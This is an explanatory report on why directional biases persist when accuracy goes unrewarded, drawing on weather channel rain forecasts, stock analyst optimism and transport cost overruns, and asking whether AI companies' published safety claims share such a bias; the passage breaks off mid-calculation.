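# Why known biases persist when accuracy is not rewarded, and whether AI safety claims share them

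## What a directional bias is, and why knowing about it need not remove it

A directional bias is error that falls mostly on one side of the truth. Such errors do not cancel out, so averaging a hundred biased estimates leaves a reader about as wrong as relying on one. Stock analysts have been too optimistic for decades, in careers that reward more than accuracy, and transport planners have underestimated costs for about as long. Why these errors persist when the records are public is as much a question about incentives and evidence as about psychology. The same question now applies to AI companies, because they publish their own estimates of how dangerous their models are.

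### Two kinds of weather forecaster

Rain forecasts are a good first example because there are many of them and each can be checked within a day or so. The National Weather Service, the US government forecaster, began giving the public rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. The review *Probability forecasting in meteorology* calls the field unique for its very large, closely evaluated sets of probability forecasts. The Weather Channel, a commercial cable network and website, publishes its own rain probabilities.

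*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 of the channel's forecasts with rain-gauge records from 42 American locations between November 2004 and January 2006. The channel gave a same-day 20% chance of rain 4,930 times, and it rained on 5.5% of those occasions. Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance of rain was 23.2%, but it rained only 18.0% of the time. This gap of about five percentage points grew to nearly nine between April and September. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% roughly matched how often it rained.

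The National Weather Service is the usual contrast because its forecasters have a reputation for good calibration, meaning that when they say 20%, it rains about 20% of the time. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American operational and experimental programmes that forecasters can give reliable probabilities. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, found more mixed results when they analysed 12.8 million forecasts from the service and two private firms, made between November 2008 and October 2010. The service beat The Weather Channel on skill, which is the share of squared error that a forecast removes compared with always stating the average frequency of rain. One day ahead in the cool season, the service scored 47% and the channel 42%. The service's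 20% and 30% forecasts came very close to the observed frequencies. But most of its other percentages failed a strict statistical test, and on average it understated the chance of rain by about two to three points one day ahead and five to six points three days ahead. Some of that bias is probably an artefact, because the service does not display a 0% chance and seldom displays 10%, and the researchers counted every blank as zero. The service's forecasts were better than the channel's, and were good at the percentage where the channel's were worst, but calling them "well calibrated" without qualification is too generous.

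The well-known explanation for the channel's lean towards forecasting rain comes from the statistician and writer Nate Silver. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Silver calls the lean deliberate and attributes it to economic incentives, since viewers curse the forecaster when rain ruins a picnic but treat an unexpectedly sunny day as a bonus. Curry (2012), in *the weatherman is not a moron*, reproduces a similar passage, which includes a remark by Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, that if its forecast had "zero bias in precipitation", the channel would "probably be in trouble".

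Bickel and Kim, who had also worked closely with Rose, offered a more mundane explanation. The channel's forecasters edited descriptions rather than percentages. When they changed "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", for example, software made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. Anything up to 29% counted as a dry forecast, so the software apparently made little distinction between 5% and 20%. The forecasters improved the forecasts overall but, through this tool, introduced the bias at low probabilities.

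Both accounts can be true. The channel would presumably have quickly fixed a software flaw that left viewers wet without warning, while a flaw that overstated the chance of rain brought few complaints. In at least one case, the channel also deliberately shaped its numbers for the audience. Bickel and colleagues report that it avoided forecasts of 50% because it believed users would read them as an admission of ignorance. In most of the country, 50% is more than twice the normal frequency of rain, so a 50% forecast is a fairly strong statement.

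The bias was still present in some places after the first study was published. *What's the chance of rain?* reports that in California and Nevada, from November 2008 to October 2010, rain followed a next-day 20% forecast 7% of the time in the warm season and 13% in the cool season. The gap between forecast and outcome was much smaller in the Southeast, where *TWC Southeast* gives 17% over all lead times in one of the two seasons. The first study's 5.5% was for same-day forecasts across the country, so comparing it with these figures does not show whether the channel had improved.

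### Bias, noise and calibration

Statisticians split error into a part that repeats and a part that scatters. For a quantity with one true value, the split is exact:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias here means the average error, including its sign. Variance measures how far the estimates scatter around their own average, and this scatter is commonly called "noise". Suppose a job will take 100 days, and two planners each estimate it five times.

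| | Estimates (days) | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Planner B | 91, 92, 93, 94, 95 | −7 | 2 | 51 |

On any single estimate, the planners are about equally inaccurate, though B looks more professional because B's numbers agree with each other. If each planner makes a hundred independent estimates with the same bias and variance, averaging them divides the variance by a hundred but leaves the bias unchanged. A's expected squared error falls to 0.5, while B's falls only to 49.02. More data, staff and rounds of review with the same bias as B's make the answer more consistent but not much more accurate.

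A single probability forecast has no obvious error of this sort. If someone gives rain a 20% chance and it rains, they may still have been right. Forecasts therefore need to be checked for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Bickel and Kim define a forecaster as calibrated if, for every probability *f*, the event happened on a fraction *f* of the occasions when the forecaster stated *f*. A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Rain fell in about 21% of the periods they studied, so someone who always forecast 21% would have had excellent calibration without helping anyone tell which periods would be wet.

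A small average error also doesn't guarantee calibration, because it can hide a bias that matters a good deal at one level of risk. In the warm seasons of 2008 to 2010, the channel's next-day forecasts were on average only 0.6 percentage points too high, yet when it forecast a 70% chance of rain, it rained 84% of the time. Its low forecasts overstated the chance of rain and its high ones understated it, so the errors largely cancelled.

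### Margins, rational leans and lies

A number can be one-sided without being a biased estimate. An engineer who expects a beam to bear ten tonnes may rate it for five to leave a safety margin. As long as the engineer keeps the two numbers separate and tells people about the gap, anyone who needs the best estimate can recover it. But if the margin becomes part of the estimate, a later reader may add a second margin or subtract one that was never there.

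A harder case is the forecast that leans because mistakes in one direction cost more. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, showed that a rational forecaster will often choose such a lean. Zellner used a loss function that the economist Hal Varian had introduced. If Δ is the forecast minus the outcome, the loss is

L(Δ) = b(e^(aΔ) − aΔ − 1)

where b is a positive scale factor. When *a* is positive, the cost of forecasting too high rises almost exponentially and the cost of forecasting too low only about in a straight line. If the forecaster's uncertainty about the outcome follows a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance *v*, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is not *m*. It is *m* − *av*/2. With a mean of 100, a variance of 50 and *a* = 0.1, the best forecast is 97.5. Raise the variance to 200 and it drops to 90. So the lean grows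 with uncertainty and vanishes when there is none.

Zellner discusses a survey in which almost all economic forecasters had underestimated inflation and most had overestimated real growth. Zellner points out that past errors alone cannot show whether the forecasters were irrational, the period was unusual, or the forecasters minded some errors more than others. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* argues that the standard tests of rationality become unreliable if forecasters mind errors in one direction even slightly more than errors in the other, so the tests can hardly distinguish such forecasters from irrational ones.

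Zellner's argument is sound, but it leaves open whose losses count. If overestimates hurt the reader, a bias away from them may serve the reader. If they hurt only the author, through angry viewers or a lost contract, the same formula makes the bias rational for the author even though it harms the reader. Bias is also harder to defend in probabilities than in single-number forecasts, because readers can weigh an honest probability against their own losses. A person who hates getting wet can cancel a picnic at a 5% chance of rain, and a person who does not care can go ahead at 40%. A channel that turns 5% into 20% has made that judgement for everybody without telling them. The defence is weaker still for estimates of danger, at least when the danger is as grave as the ones that AI companies test for. Underestimating such a danger usually harms the public more than overestimating it by the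 same amount, so a rational bias on the public's behalf would overstate the danger, and a bias towards reassurance needs another explanation.

A directional bias can be strategic or sincere. It is strategic when an author reports something other than what they believe because the report itself brings a reward, and sincere when the author believes the mistaken estimate. On Silver's account, the channel's bias is strategic. On Bickel and Kim's, forecasters may have chosen their words honestly while the software supplied a bad number. Both kinds of bias produce the same errors, so evidence of a directional bias is not evidence of dishonesty. People more often forget that an author's evident honesty is no evidence that the estimate is unbiased.

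### Feedback without reward

Feedback and reward might each correct a bias, but people often treat them as the same thing. Forecasters get feedback when they learn what happened, and they are rewarded when being right brings them something, such as pay, promotion or credibility. A forecaster may get plenty of feedback but little reward for accuracy.

An old experiment suggests that feedback alone does much to correct bias. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) reports 771 sets of forecasts collected from fourteen National Weather Service forecasters in St. Louis between November 1972 and March 1973. The forecasters estimated the chance of rain at particular points and the chance of rain somewhere in the area, meaning at one or more of twenty gauges. The area figure can never be lower than the highest point figure, and it is usually higher. The point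 forecasts were "quite reliable and accurate", but the area forecasts were on average considerably too low.

The forecasters had no obvious motive to shade the area forecasts. The most likely difference between the two kinds of forecast is practice. The official forecast was a point probability, which the service checked at one official gauge, so the forecasters had years of experience with point forecasts and almost none with area forecasts. Confusion over definitions may also have contributed, since fewer than half of nearly 700 forecasters in a survey preferred the official definition, although the response sheets in St. Louis defined each term. Under either explanation, the directional bias was sincere, and the forecasters' skill at point forecasts did not carry over to area forecasts, where they had no track record.

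*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), a theoretical paper, found that people who learn each event's outcome before assessing the next should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, they should expect it only if they regard the events as independent. Independence is a strong condition, and it fails whenever one mistaken assumption affects a whole set of estimates.

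The Weather Channel had feedback every day, and Rose evidently knew about the lean. If Silver is right, the channel had no reason to care, because its audience punished one kind of error and forgave the other. The National Weather Service at least tracks accuracy. Its Weather Prediction Center (WPC) has published monthly charts showing its rain forecasts' Brier scores (the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for none) and how much those forecasts improved on an automated system's. A public score like this is mostly feedback, but it becomes a reward to the extent that someone's standing depends on it.

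### The argument about AI safety claims

AI companies produce several kinds of documents that contain or support estimates of danger. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing the tests and safeguards. Some companies also publish periodic risk reports, in which they argue how much risk their models pose. In all of these, the reassuring direction is toward less dangerous ability, stronger safeguards and lower risk.

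The case for expecting a directional bias in such documents has five premises.

1. A reassuring estimate brings its author a reward.
2. Accuracy brings a weak reward or none.
3. Outcomes rarely expose the error.
4. Readers cannot fully discount the estimate.
5. AI companies make their safety claims under these conditions.

The first four premises imply that a bias towards reassurance, once present, will persist even if everybody knows that estimates of this kind tend to have it. The fifth extends this conclusion to AI. The argument explains only why the bias persists; the bias might have begun with a lie, wishful thinking or a piece of software. The argument also cannot show that any particular system card is wrong.

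The third premise, that outcomes are rare or late, was false in the weather case. Rain exposed the error within hours, yet the bias lasted for years. So rare or late outcomes probably make a bias harder to remove but aren't necessary for it to persist.

If every viewer knew that the channel's 20% chance of rain meant 5%, the number would mislead no one. *What's the chance of rain?* in effect provides a table for converting the channel's percentages into real ones. But it took 210,545 forecasts and outcomes to fill in the warm-season half of that table for California and Nevada, and the result would be wrong for the Southeast. A reader who suspects a bias but has no such record can only guess how much to discount, and will discount honest authors' claims too much and other authors' claims too little.

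Each premise is an empirical claim that could be false even if the rest are true. This report therefore tests each one separately, starting with the premise about reward, in a profession where accuracy is easy to measure.

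## Rewards that favour optimism: the case of stock analysts

Stock analysts at brokerages and investment banks forecast how much companies will earn and recommend whether to buy, hold or sell their shares. The companies later announce their actual earnings, so anyone can score the forecasts, and many researchers have done so. Brown, Call and colleagues (2013) searched an online archive of social science papers in early 2013 and found 1,946 with "analyst" in the abstract. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) lists studies from 1985 onwards that found the forecasts too high on average.

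### A forecaster with a reason to aim high

A small model shows how such a bias can survive even when the forecaster knows better and the employer pays for accuracy. Let *f* be the forecast and *x* the outcome. The forecaster gains *b* for each unit by which the forecast is higher, and loses *a* times the squared error:

payoff = bf − a(f − x)²

If the forecaster's honest expectation of *x* is *m*, with variance *v*, the expected payoff is

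bf − a(f − m)² − av

Raising the forecast a little earns *b* per unit and costs 2*a*(*f* − *m*) per unit. It pays to keep going until these are equal, which happens at

f = m + b/(2a)

The bias is therefore *b*/(2*a*), and it grows as the weight on accuracy shrinks.

Suppose an analyst expects a company to earn 200 cents a share. Each extra cent in the forecast is worth $400 to the analyst in bonuses and goodwill, and the penalty for error is $20 times the square of the error in cents. The best forecast is then 210 cents, because 400/(2 × 20) = 10. The exaggeration earns the analyst $4,000 and costs $2,000 in penalties. If the employer halves the penalty, the bias doubles to 20 cents. If the employer multiplies the penalty by ten, the bias falls to one cent. Some bias remains because the squared penalty for a small enough exaggeration is always less than the reward.

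The analyst's best forecast does not depend on the variance *v*, so better data would not reduce the bias. An analyst who knew that earnings would be 200 cents would still forecast 210. In Zellner's model of lopsided losses, by contrast, the bias disappears once the forecaster is certain.

*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) analyses a related but more elaborate model, in which the market rewards forecasters for leaning one way. There too the bias grows with the reward, and it shrinks as public information becomes more precise. Without that reward, forecasters still distort their reports, staying too close to the consensus when they want to look well informed and straying too far from it when they compete to be the single most accurate. But these errors average out to zero, so the model produces a directional bias only when the reward favours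 one direction.

### Why readers cannot just subtract the bias

If every analyst had the same *b* and *a*, and readers knew both, readers could subtract ten cents from every forecast without losing any information. Even then, the habit of inflating forecasts would be hard to break, because if one analyst began reporting an honest 200 cents, readers would take it to mean 190.

In practice *b* differs between analysts, and readers cannot see it. Suppose half of them add nothing and half add 20 cents, and a reader with little other information sees a forecast of 210 cents. The analyst may be honest and expect 210, or may be a promoter who expects 190. Subtracting the average bias of 10 cents gives 200, which is right on average but 10 cents too low for the honest analyst and 10 cents too high for the promoter. The correction also gives the honest analyst less reason to be honest, since readers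 will mark the forecast down anyway.

Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, show that any investor uncertainty about an analyst's incentives prevents the analyst from conveying everything he or she knows. Under some conditions, an analyst with no conflict of interest can convey bad news credibly, but never good news. Roughly, this is because an analyst who wants to promote a stock has a strong reason to spread good news and little reason to spread bad news, so only bad news distinguishes the honest analyst. In their model, coarse categories like the ones brokerages use (buy, hold, sell) arise on their own because investors would not believe a finer scale.

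Many investors do not discount analysts' recommendations at all. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) separated small trades on the New York Stock Exchange, mostly by individuals, from large ones, mostly by institutions. Large traders discounted the recommendations, reacting weakly or not at all to a "buy" and tending to sell on a "hold". Small traders took them literally, even when the analyst's own bank had sold the company's shares to the public. As long as some investors buy when they read "buy", optimism brings in business, and *b* stays above zero.

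### What brokerages rewarded

The model assumes that analysts are rewarded for optimism. Hong and Kubik tested this assumption on the forecasts of 12,336 analysts at 619 American brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They could not see salaries, so they used job moves to measure rewards. Each year they classed about ten houses as high-status, choosing those with the most analysts named in *Institutional Investor* magazine's poll of money managers. These houses employed about 23% of analysts, and pay at the top could exceed $15 million a year. A move from a lesser house to a high-status one counted as a promotion, and the reverse as a demotion. Among analysts with at least three years' experience, 2.73% of those at lesser houses moved up in a given year and 7.77% of those at high-status houses moved down.

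To measure accuracy, Hong and Kubik ranked the analysts who followed each stock by the size of their errors, turned the ranks into scores from 0 to 100, and averaged each analyst's scores over three years. They measured optimism as the share of an analyst's forecasts that were above the other analysts' average. They estimated how each measure changed the odds of a move, holding constant the year, the brokerage house, the analyst's experience, the number of companies the analyst followed, and the number of other analysts who followed those companies. For optimism, they also held accuracy constant.

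| Analyst's position over three years | Chance of moving up | Chance of moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate tenth | 41% higher | 32% lower (not statistically significant) |
| Least accurate tenth | 52% lower | 62% higher |
| Most optimistic tenth | 90% higher | 38% lower |
| Least optimistic tenth | no clear effect | no clear effect |

So brokerages did reward accuracy, and they punished large errors quite severely. A bias can still last if optimism earns some reward on top of the reward for accuracy, as it did for the analysts who stood out for optimism. In the model, a profession that never rewards accuracy is the limiting case, where *a* is zero and no forecast is too high.

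The data are too limited to show that optimism was rewarded twice as much as accuracy, even though 90% is about twice 41%. The promotion results rest on only about 170 promotions (2.73% of 6,143 yearly observations), so the estimates have wide margins of error. Job moves are also an imperfect measure of pay. In a survey of 365 analysts by Brown and colleagues, industry knowledge and client investors' votes for brokers' research ranked as the main drivers of pay. Brokerages may well promote people who know their industry, and those people may also forecast well.

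An analyst's accuracy ranking against rivals predicted job moves, but the absolute size of the analyst's errors showed no clear link with them. Ranking is a sensible way to compare analysts when some companies are harder to forecast than others, but when brokerages reward relative accuracy, they do little to discourage an error that everyone shares. The average ranking score on each stock is always 50, so if all the analysts who follow a company add ten cents to their forecasts, they lose nothing as a group.

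Accuracy mattered less to an analyst's career, and optimism mattered more, when the employer had more at stake. An investment bank that underwrites a company's share offering sells the new shares to investors for a fee, so it does not want its analysts to discourage buyers. On average, only about 3% of the stocks an analyst followed were recent offerings that the analyst's own bank had led. For an analyst who followed no such stocks, being in the least accurate tenth raised the chance of demotion by about six percentage points. Increasing the share of such stocks by five percentage points reduced this effect by about two points. Extreme optimism lowered the chance of demotion by 1.7 points for an analyst who followed no such stocks, and the same five-point increase added about three points to that reduction. Both differences are significant only at the 10% level.

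The late 1990s stock market boom seems to have had a similar effect. Being in the least accurate tenth of analysts raised the chance of a demotion by 8.1 percentage points before 1996, but by about 4.6 points from 1996 to 2000. Optimistic analysts were less likely to be demoted, by about two points in the earlier period and about four in the later one. That change is significant only at the 14% level, so the evidence that accuracy counted for less is stronger than the evidence that optimism counted for more.

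Hong and Kubik suggest that some analysts stayed realistic despite these rewards because of conscience, and also because optimism takes some skill. A forecast comes with a long report, and an analyst has to support a high number with a business case that clients will believe.

### Favours to management and to future employers

Access to company managers is another source of *b*, alongside underwriting fees. Managers know more about next quarter's earnings than any outsider does, and until October 2000 American law let them share that information privately with analysts they liked. Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts’ Access to Management*, studied how analysts won managers' favour.

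The study compared each analyst's first and last forecasts of a company's annual earnings with the actual figure, using 228,904 observations from 1983 to 2000. The analysts who fared best started too high and finished at or below the actual figure. This pattern suits managers. Insiders can usually sell their own shares only after an earnings announcement, when an optimistic forecast for the coming year props up the price. A low forecast just before the next announcement then gives the company a target it can beat.

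Analysts who followed this pattern made more accurate final forecasts than their rivals and were less likely to lose their jobs. Both effects tended to be stronger where insiders were selling heavily and where earnings were hard to predict, the conditions in which a manager's favour would be most useful. They also held at brokerages with no investment banking business, so underwriting cannot fully explain them. The effect on jobs was modest. In a typical year 15% of analysts lost their positions, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the pattern lowered that risk by about one percentage point. A similar increase in accuracy lowered it by nearly four points.

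If Ke and Yu are right about the cause, rewarding accuracy can itself encourage bias. On their account, analysts biased their early forecasts to get information that made their later ones more accurate, and brokerages rewarded them for the later ones. A bias that changes direction during the year is also easy to miss, because the errors partly cancel in an average over all forecasts, as they did in The Weather Channel's warm-season forecasts.

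Ke and Yu's results also qualify Hong and Kubik's. When they added the earlier study's measure of optimism to their analysis, the more optimistic analysts were less accurate and more likely to lose their jobs. But the two studies count different events. Hong and Kubik looked at moves between more and less prestigious houses, while most of Ke and Yu's job losses were analysts who disappeared from the database, some of whom may have left for something better. Optimism could therefore have helped analysts move to more prestigious houses without helping them stay in the profession. Still, the claim that Wall Street rewarded every kind of optimism is too strong.

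Analysts who cover banks may also favour a bank because they could work there next, rather than because its management is a client or a source. Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017), in *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, found that analysts' earnings forecasts for banks that might hire them followed the same pattern, relatively high at the start of the year and relatively low at the end. The same analysts did not do this for banks that were unlikely to hire them. This comparison helps separate the effect of career incentives from that of an optimistic temperament, which would affect all of an analyst's forecasts. Analysts whose forecasts for potential employers were more biased were also more likely to move to a bank with a better reputation.

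### Two messages about one company

This evidence shows that analysts were rewarded for bias, but not that they knew they were biased. An analyst might sincerely admire the companies that the bank chose to underwrite, because the bank presumably thought well of them too and analysts have some say in which stocks they follow.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar distinguished sincere from strategic optimism by comparing an analyst's recommendation and earnings forecast for the same company. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too positive in both. An analyst who is trying to influence investors should be more positive in the recommendation, because small investors, who are more trusting, followed recommendations, while large investors followed forecasts.

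Malmendier and Shanthikumar's data on American stocks ran from February 1994 to December 2002. Fewer than 5% of all recommendations were "sell" or "strong sell". Affiliated analysts, whose bank had recently underwritten the company's shares, gave more positive recommendations than other analysts did, but their annual earnings forecasts were lower on average. The affiliated analysts with the most optimistic recommendations also tended to have the most pessimistic forecasts, while unaffiliated analysts with more optimistic recommendations tended to have more optimistic forecasts. Affiliated analysts waited 43 days longer than others before changing a recommendation, but they updated their forecasts about as promptly as other analysts did.

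Sincere optimism does not easily explain why affiliated analysts combined favourable recommendations with low earnings forecasts. An analyst could honestly expect poor earnings and still think the shares cheap, but unaffiliated analysts should then show the same pattern, and their recommendations and forecasts moved together. The low forecasts may not have been honest either, since they gave managers a target to beat. However, analysts at banks that had recently underwritten a company's bonds, or would soon underwrite its shares, were also optimistic in their annual earnings forecasts. The evidence for strategic bias is therefore strongest for banks that had already underwritten the company's shares, and sincere optimism remains a good explanation for the unaffiliated analysts.

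The model explains why an analyst exaggerates more in recommendations than in earnings forecasts if *a*, the weight on accuracy, is smaller for recommendations. Institutional clients, who vote in the polls that establish analysts' reputations, watch earnings forecasts closely. Malmendier and Shanthikumar cite an earlier finding that forecast accuracy affected analysts' job turnover but the returns on their recommendations did not.

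The practice also seems to have continued to benefit analysts. *The cost of speaking in two tongues* (Li and Xing, 2019) found that analysts who combined a high recommendation with a low forecast lost some accuracy on those companies, but that the combination helped them keep their place or avoid demotion.

### What reform changed

American regulators have targeted several of these rewards. From October 2000, Regulation Fair Disclosure barred companies from giving important information to selected people in private. Ke and Yu cite a study by Chen and Matsumoto which found that, before the rule, analysts who upgraded a stock became more accurate than those who downgraded it. This advantage disappeared after the rule, which suggests that managers could no longer reward favourable analysts with private information, or at least not as easily.

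The Global Settlement of 2003 and 2004 dealt with underwriting. Twelve investment banks agreed to the $1.5 billion settlement after a scandal over analysts who published positive research to help their banks win business (Stempel, 2025, *Two investment banks seek freedom from US SEC analyst research settlement*). Its main requirements were barriers between analysts and bankers, money for independent research, and standard disclosures (Freshfields, 2025, *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement*).

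In the model, the barriers should lower *b* for the business they cover and leave the other sources unchanged. The evidence from banking analysts fits this. Horton and colleagues found that analysts favoured possible future employers more after the settlement than before it. Perhaps the next job mattered more once bankers had less say over the current one, but the finding does not show the cause. Europe's 2018 rules targeted trading commissions by making fund managers pay for research separately from trades. That should also weaken one reason to promote shares, but analysts may still want to please a company's management or a future employer.

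Competition between analysts is another possible remedy, but the evidence is mixed. Marinovic and colleagues cite a study of brokerage mergers by Hong and Kacperczyk, which found that bias tends to fall as competition rises. But Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that affiliated analysts' recommendations were more positive when more analysts covered the stock. These results are compatible if competition reduces bias mainly where someone scores analysts' accuracy, which would apply to their forecasts but not their recommendations.

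Optimism persisted as late as 2017. *Earnings Forecasts* (Batchelor, 2017) discusses a study which found that analysts consistently overestimated American companies' annual earnings early in each year and only partly corrected the error later. Batchelor blames misplaced incentives. The timing fits Ke and Yu's account, in which analysts start with high forecasts to please managers, but early optimism alone would fit sincere hope just as well.

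In December 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, agreed to lift the settlement's remaining restrictions, subject to a court's approval (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*). FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, reports that the court has approved the change. FINRA's general rule on analysts still applies. If the settlement's stricter barriers were limiting a bias that this rule does not limit, forecasts and recommendations at the affected banks should now become more optimistic relative to those at other brokerages.

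### Forecasters who may believe their forecasts

The best-known evidence against strategic explanations comes from a different group of professional forecasters. *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?* (Ehrbeck and Waldmann, 1996) starts from the idea that clients judge forecasters by how their forecasts behave before anyone knows the outcome. Able forecasters may, for example, revise their forecasts less because their early ones were good. Weaker forecasters who want to look able should therefore imitate such patterns, which would bias their forecasts in the directions typical of able forecasters. In the data, forecasts were instead biased in the directions typical of forecasters with large errors. Forecasters who want to look able would not imitate the worst performers, so Ehrbeck and Waldmann rejected their strategic models and took the result to be consistent with psychological explanations.

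This is a serious problem for the view that professionals bias their forecasts to look clever. It is much less of a problem for the *b*/(2*a*) model, in which forecasters gain from a high forecast whether or not they look skilled. The study is a good reason not to assume a hidden motive whenever experts make systematic errors, but it did not test whether people exaggerate when they are rewarded for it.

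Other studies of economic forecasters do find signs of strategic behaviour, but of a kind that need not bias forecasts in one direction. In *Rational bias in macroeconomic forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1997) modelled forecasters whose employers value both accuracy and the publicity that comes from being right. In their model, a correct forecast brings more publicity if nobody else made it, so forecasters with identical information make different forecasts. As the model predicted, how far forecasters strayed from the consensus varied with the industry they worked in, across twenty years of forecasts of American economic growth. Marinovic and colleagues estimated that forecasters in *Business Week*'s yearly surveys from 1972 to 2004 gave their private information about twice the weight it deserved, but noted that overconfidence would produce the same result.

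The analysts' job moves also have two possible explanations, because Hong and Kubik's numbers would look much the same whether analysts shaded their forecasts to win promotion or brokerages preferred to hire people who were already optimistic. Ke and Yu warn researchers that less biased analysts are less likely to survive in the profession, so a study that includes only people with several years of forecasts starts with a sample skewed towards more biased analysts. Promotion and dismissal could therefore make a profession's forecasts more optimistic even if every analyst believed the numbers they reported.

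## Selection without lying: the case of transport projects

Selection can act on estimates as well as on the people who make them. For example, one group of researchers examined a large record of cost overruns in transport projects and concluded that planners lie. Another group showed that honest planners could have produced much the same record.

### The record of 258 projects

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared estimated and actual construction costs for 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries. The projects were worth about $90 billion in total and were completed between 1927 and 1998. For each project, the researchers calculated how far the final cost exceeded the budget at the time of the decision to build, after adjusting for inflation.

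| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% | 38.4 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% | 62.4 |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% | 29.9 |
| All | 258 | 27.6% | 38.7 |

Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects. The low estimates also missed by a wider margin than the high ones did.

The researchers then checked whether estimates had improved over time. They knew the year of decision for 111 projects, going back to 1910, and found no significant link between that year and the size of the overrun. They found a similar result for the year of completion, which they knew for 246 projects. They concluded that underestimation was about as large as it had been 10, 30 and 70 years earlier. This is a little too strong, because such scattered data could hide a trend. But decades of spending on better data and methods had produced no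 improvement large enough to detect.

### From the pattern to an accusation

Flyvbjerg and colleagues reached their explanation mainly by elimination.

1. Honest technical errors, such as poor data or unforeseen geology, should fall about equally on both sides of the truth. These errors fell mostly on one side, and chance would produce such a pattern less than once in a thousand times.
2. Errors due to inexperience or crude methods should shrink as planners learn and methods improve. The overruns did not shrink.
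3. Sincere optimism should fade for the same reason. A whole profession is unlikely to deceive itself for 70 years.
4. Promoters gain when a project goes ahead and seldom suffer when it costs more than they promised. Deliberate underestimation therefore explains both the direction of the errors and their persistence.

They concluded that the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation, that is, lying", but wrote that they had not provided final proof, since one cannot tell from cost figures what anyone intended.

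They relied on interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs for evidence of forecasters' intentions. American planners, engineers and economists told him that they had to "cook" forecasts until the numbers satisfied their superiors. One planner repeatedly lowered the forecast costs and raised the forecast passenger numbers for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the finished project disappointed, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts. Wachs's sample was small, and he acknowledged that most of the evidence was circumstantial.

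The difference between roads and rail seemed to fit too. Most American highway money goes to the states by formula, so a state gains little from a low estimate, whereas large rail projects more often have to win a vote or a competitive grant. Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculated that this might be why road estimates were more accurate.

The third step assumes that planners learn how their estimates turned out and have reason to care. The St. Louis weather forecasters had years of practice but no track record on area forecasts, and their case shows that an experienced profession can keep a sincere bias when it lacks the right feedback. The first step has a more serious flaw, although the study's loudest critics focused on other points.

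### The dispute over baselines and scope

Forster (2018), in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, quotes at length from a paper by Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two construction researchers in Australia, who called the 2002 findings "akin to fake news". One of their objections is that the findings measure overruns from the estimate at the decision to build, which planners make before they have a detailed design and which different governments reach at different stages. They would rather measure from the budget set when contracts are signed, which generally gives smaller overruns.

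Another objection is that a project's scope changes between its conception and its opening, so the final bill may be for something bigger or better than what the planners priced. Los Angeles, for example, added safer crossings, better sidewalks and new fences to its Blue Line light railway at substantial cost. On this view, much of an overrun is the cost of such changes, not the result of an error or a lie in the original estimate.

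Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract is the right starting point for judging a contractor. To judge whether politicians knew what they were agreeing to, one has to use the figure they had when they agreed, because a later budget cannot have informed that decision. This largely answers the objection. The same reasoning helps with changes in scope. Planners know that projects grow, even if they cannot know how a particular one will, so an estimate that leaves out growth every time is too low for a predictable reason.

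The two sides also disagreed about the data. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui said that the 2002 paper's 258 projects were too few and unrepresentative, and cited an Australian study in which only 34% of projects ran over budget. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors answered that the paper had itself called the sample unrepresentative. They argued that the true record was probably worse, since managers with embarrassing overruns have reason to withhold their figures. They also said that later datasets of 806 and 2,062 projects had confirmed the results. The Australian study had assumed no early overruns on the 68% of projects for which it lacked early costs, and had dropped 56 of the largest overruns from its main dataset. An earlier study by Love had found overruns on 55 of 58 Australian projects, even when measured from the contract.

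The overruns are real, and the errors mostly go in one direction, but their cause is less settled. In 2002, Flyvbjerg and two colleagues rejected optimism as a primary cause. The 2018 reply instead names human bias, "psychological and political", as the root cause and treats delusion and deception as complementary, which is a weaker claim than that planners mostly lie. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) then challenged the psychological part in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, arguing that the case for the planning fallacy (the habit of expecting one's own project to go better than similar ones did) rests on flawed methods.

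The 2018 reply also repeats the first step of the old argument, that honest errors would be random or nearly so. Two Scandinavian transport economists had shown in 2013 why honest errors need not be random.

### How choosing the cheapest produces an overrun

Suppose a minister is choosing between five proposed railways, each of which would actually cost 100. A separate team estimates the cost of each one. The teams' errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20, so no team tends to overestimate or underestimate. The minister approves the railway with the lowest estimate.

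The lowest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations below the mean. The expected estimate for the approved railway is therefore

100 − 1.163 × 20 ≈ 77

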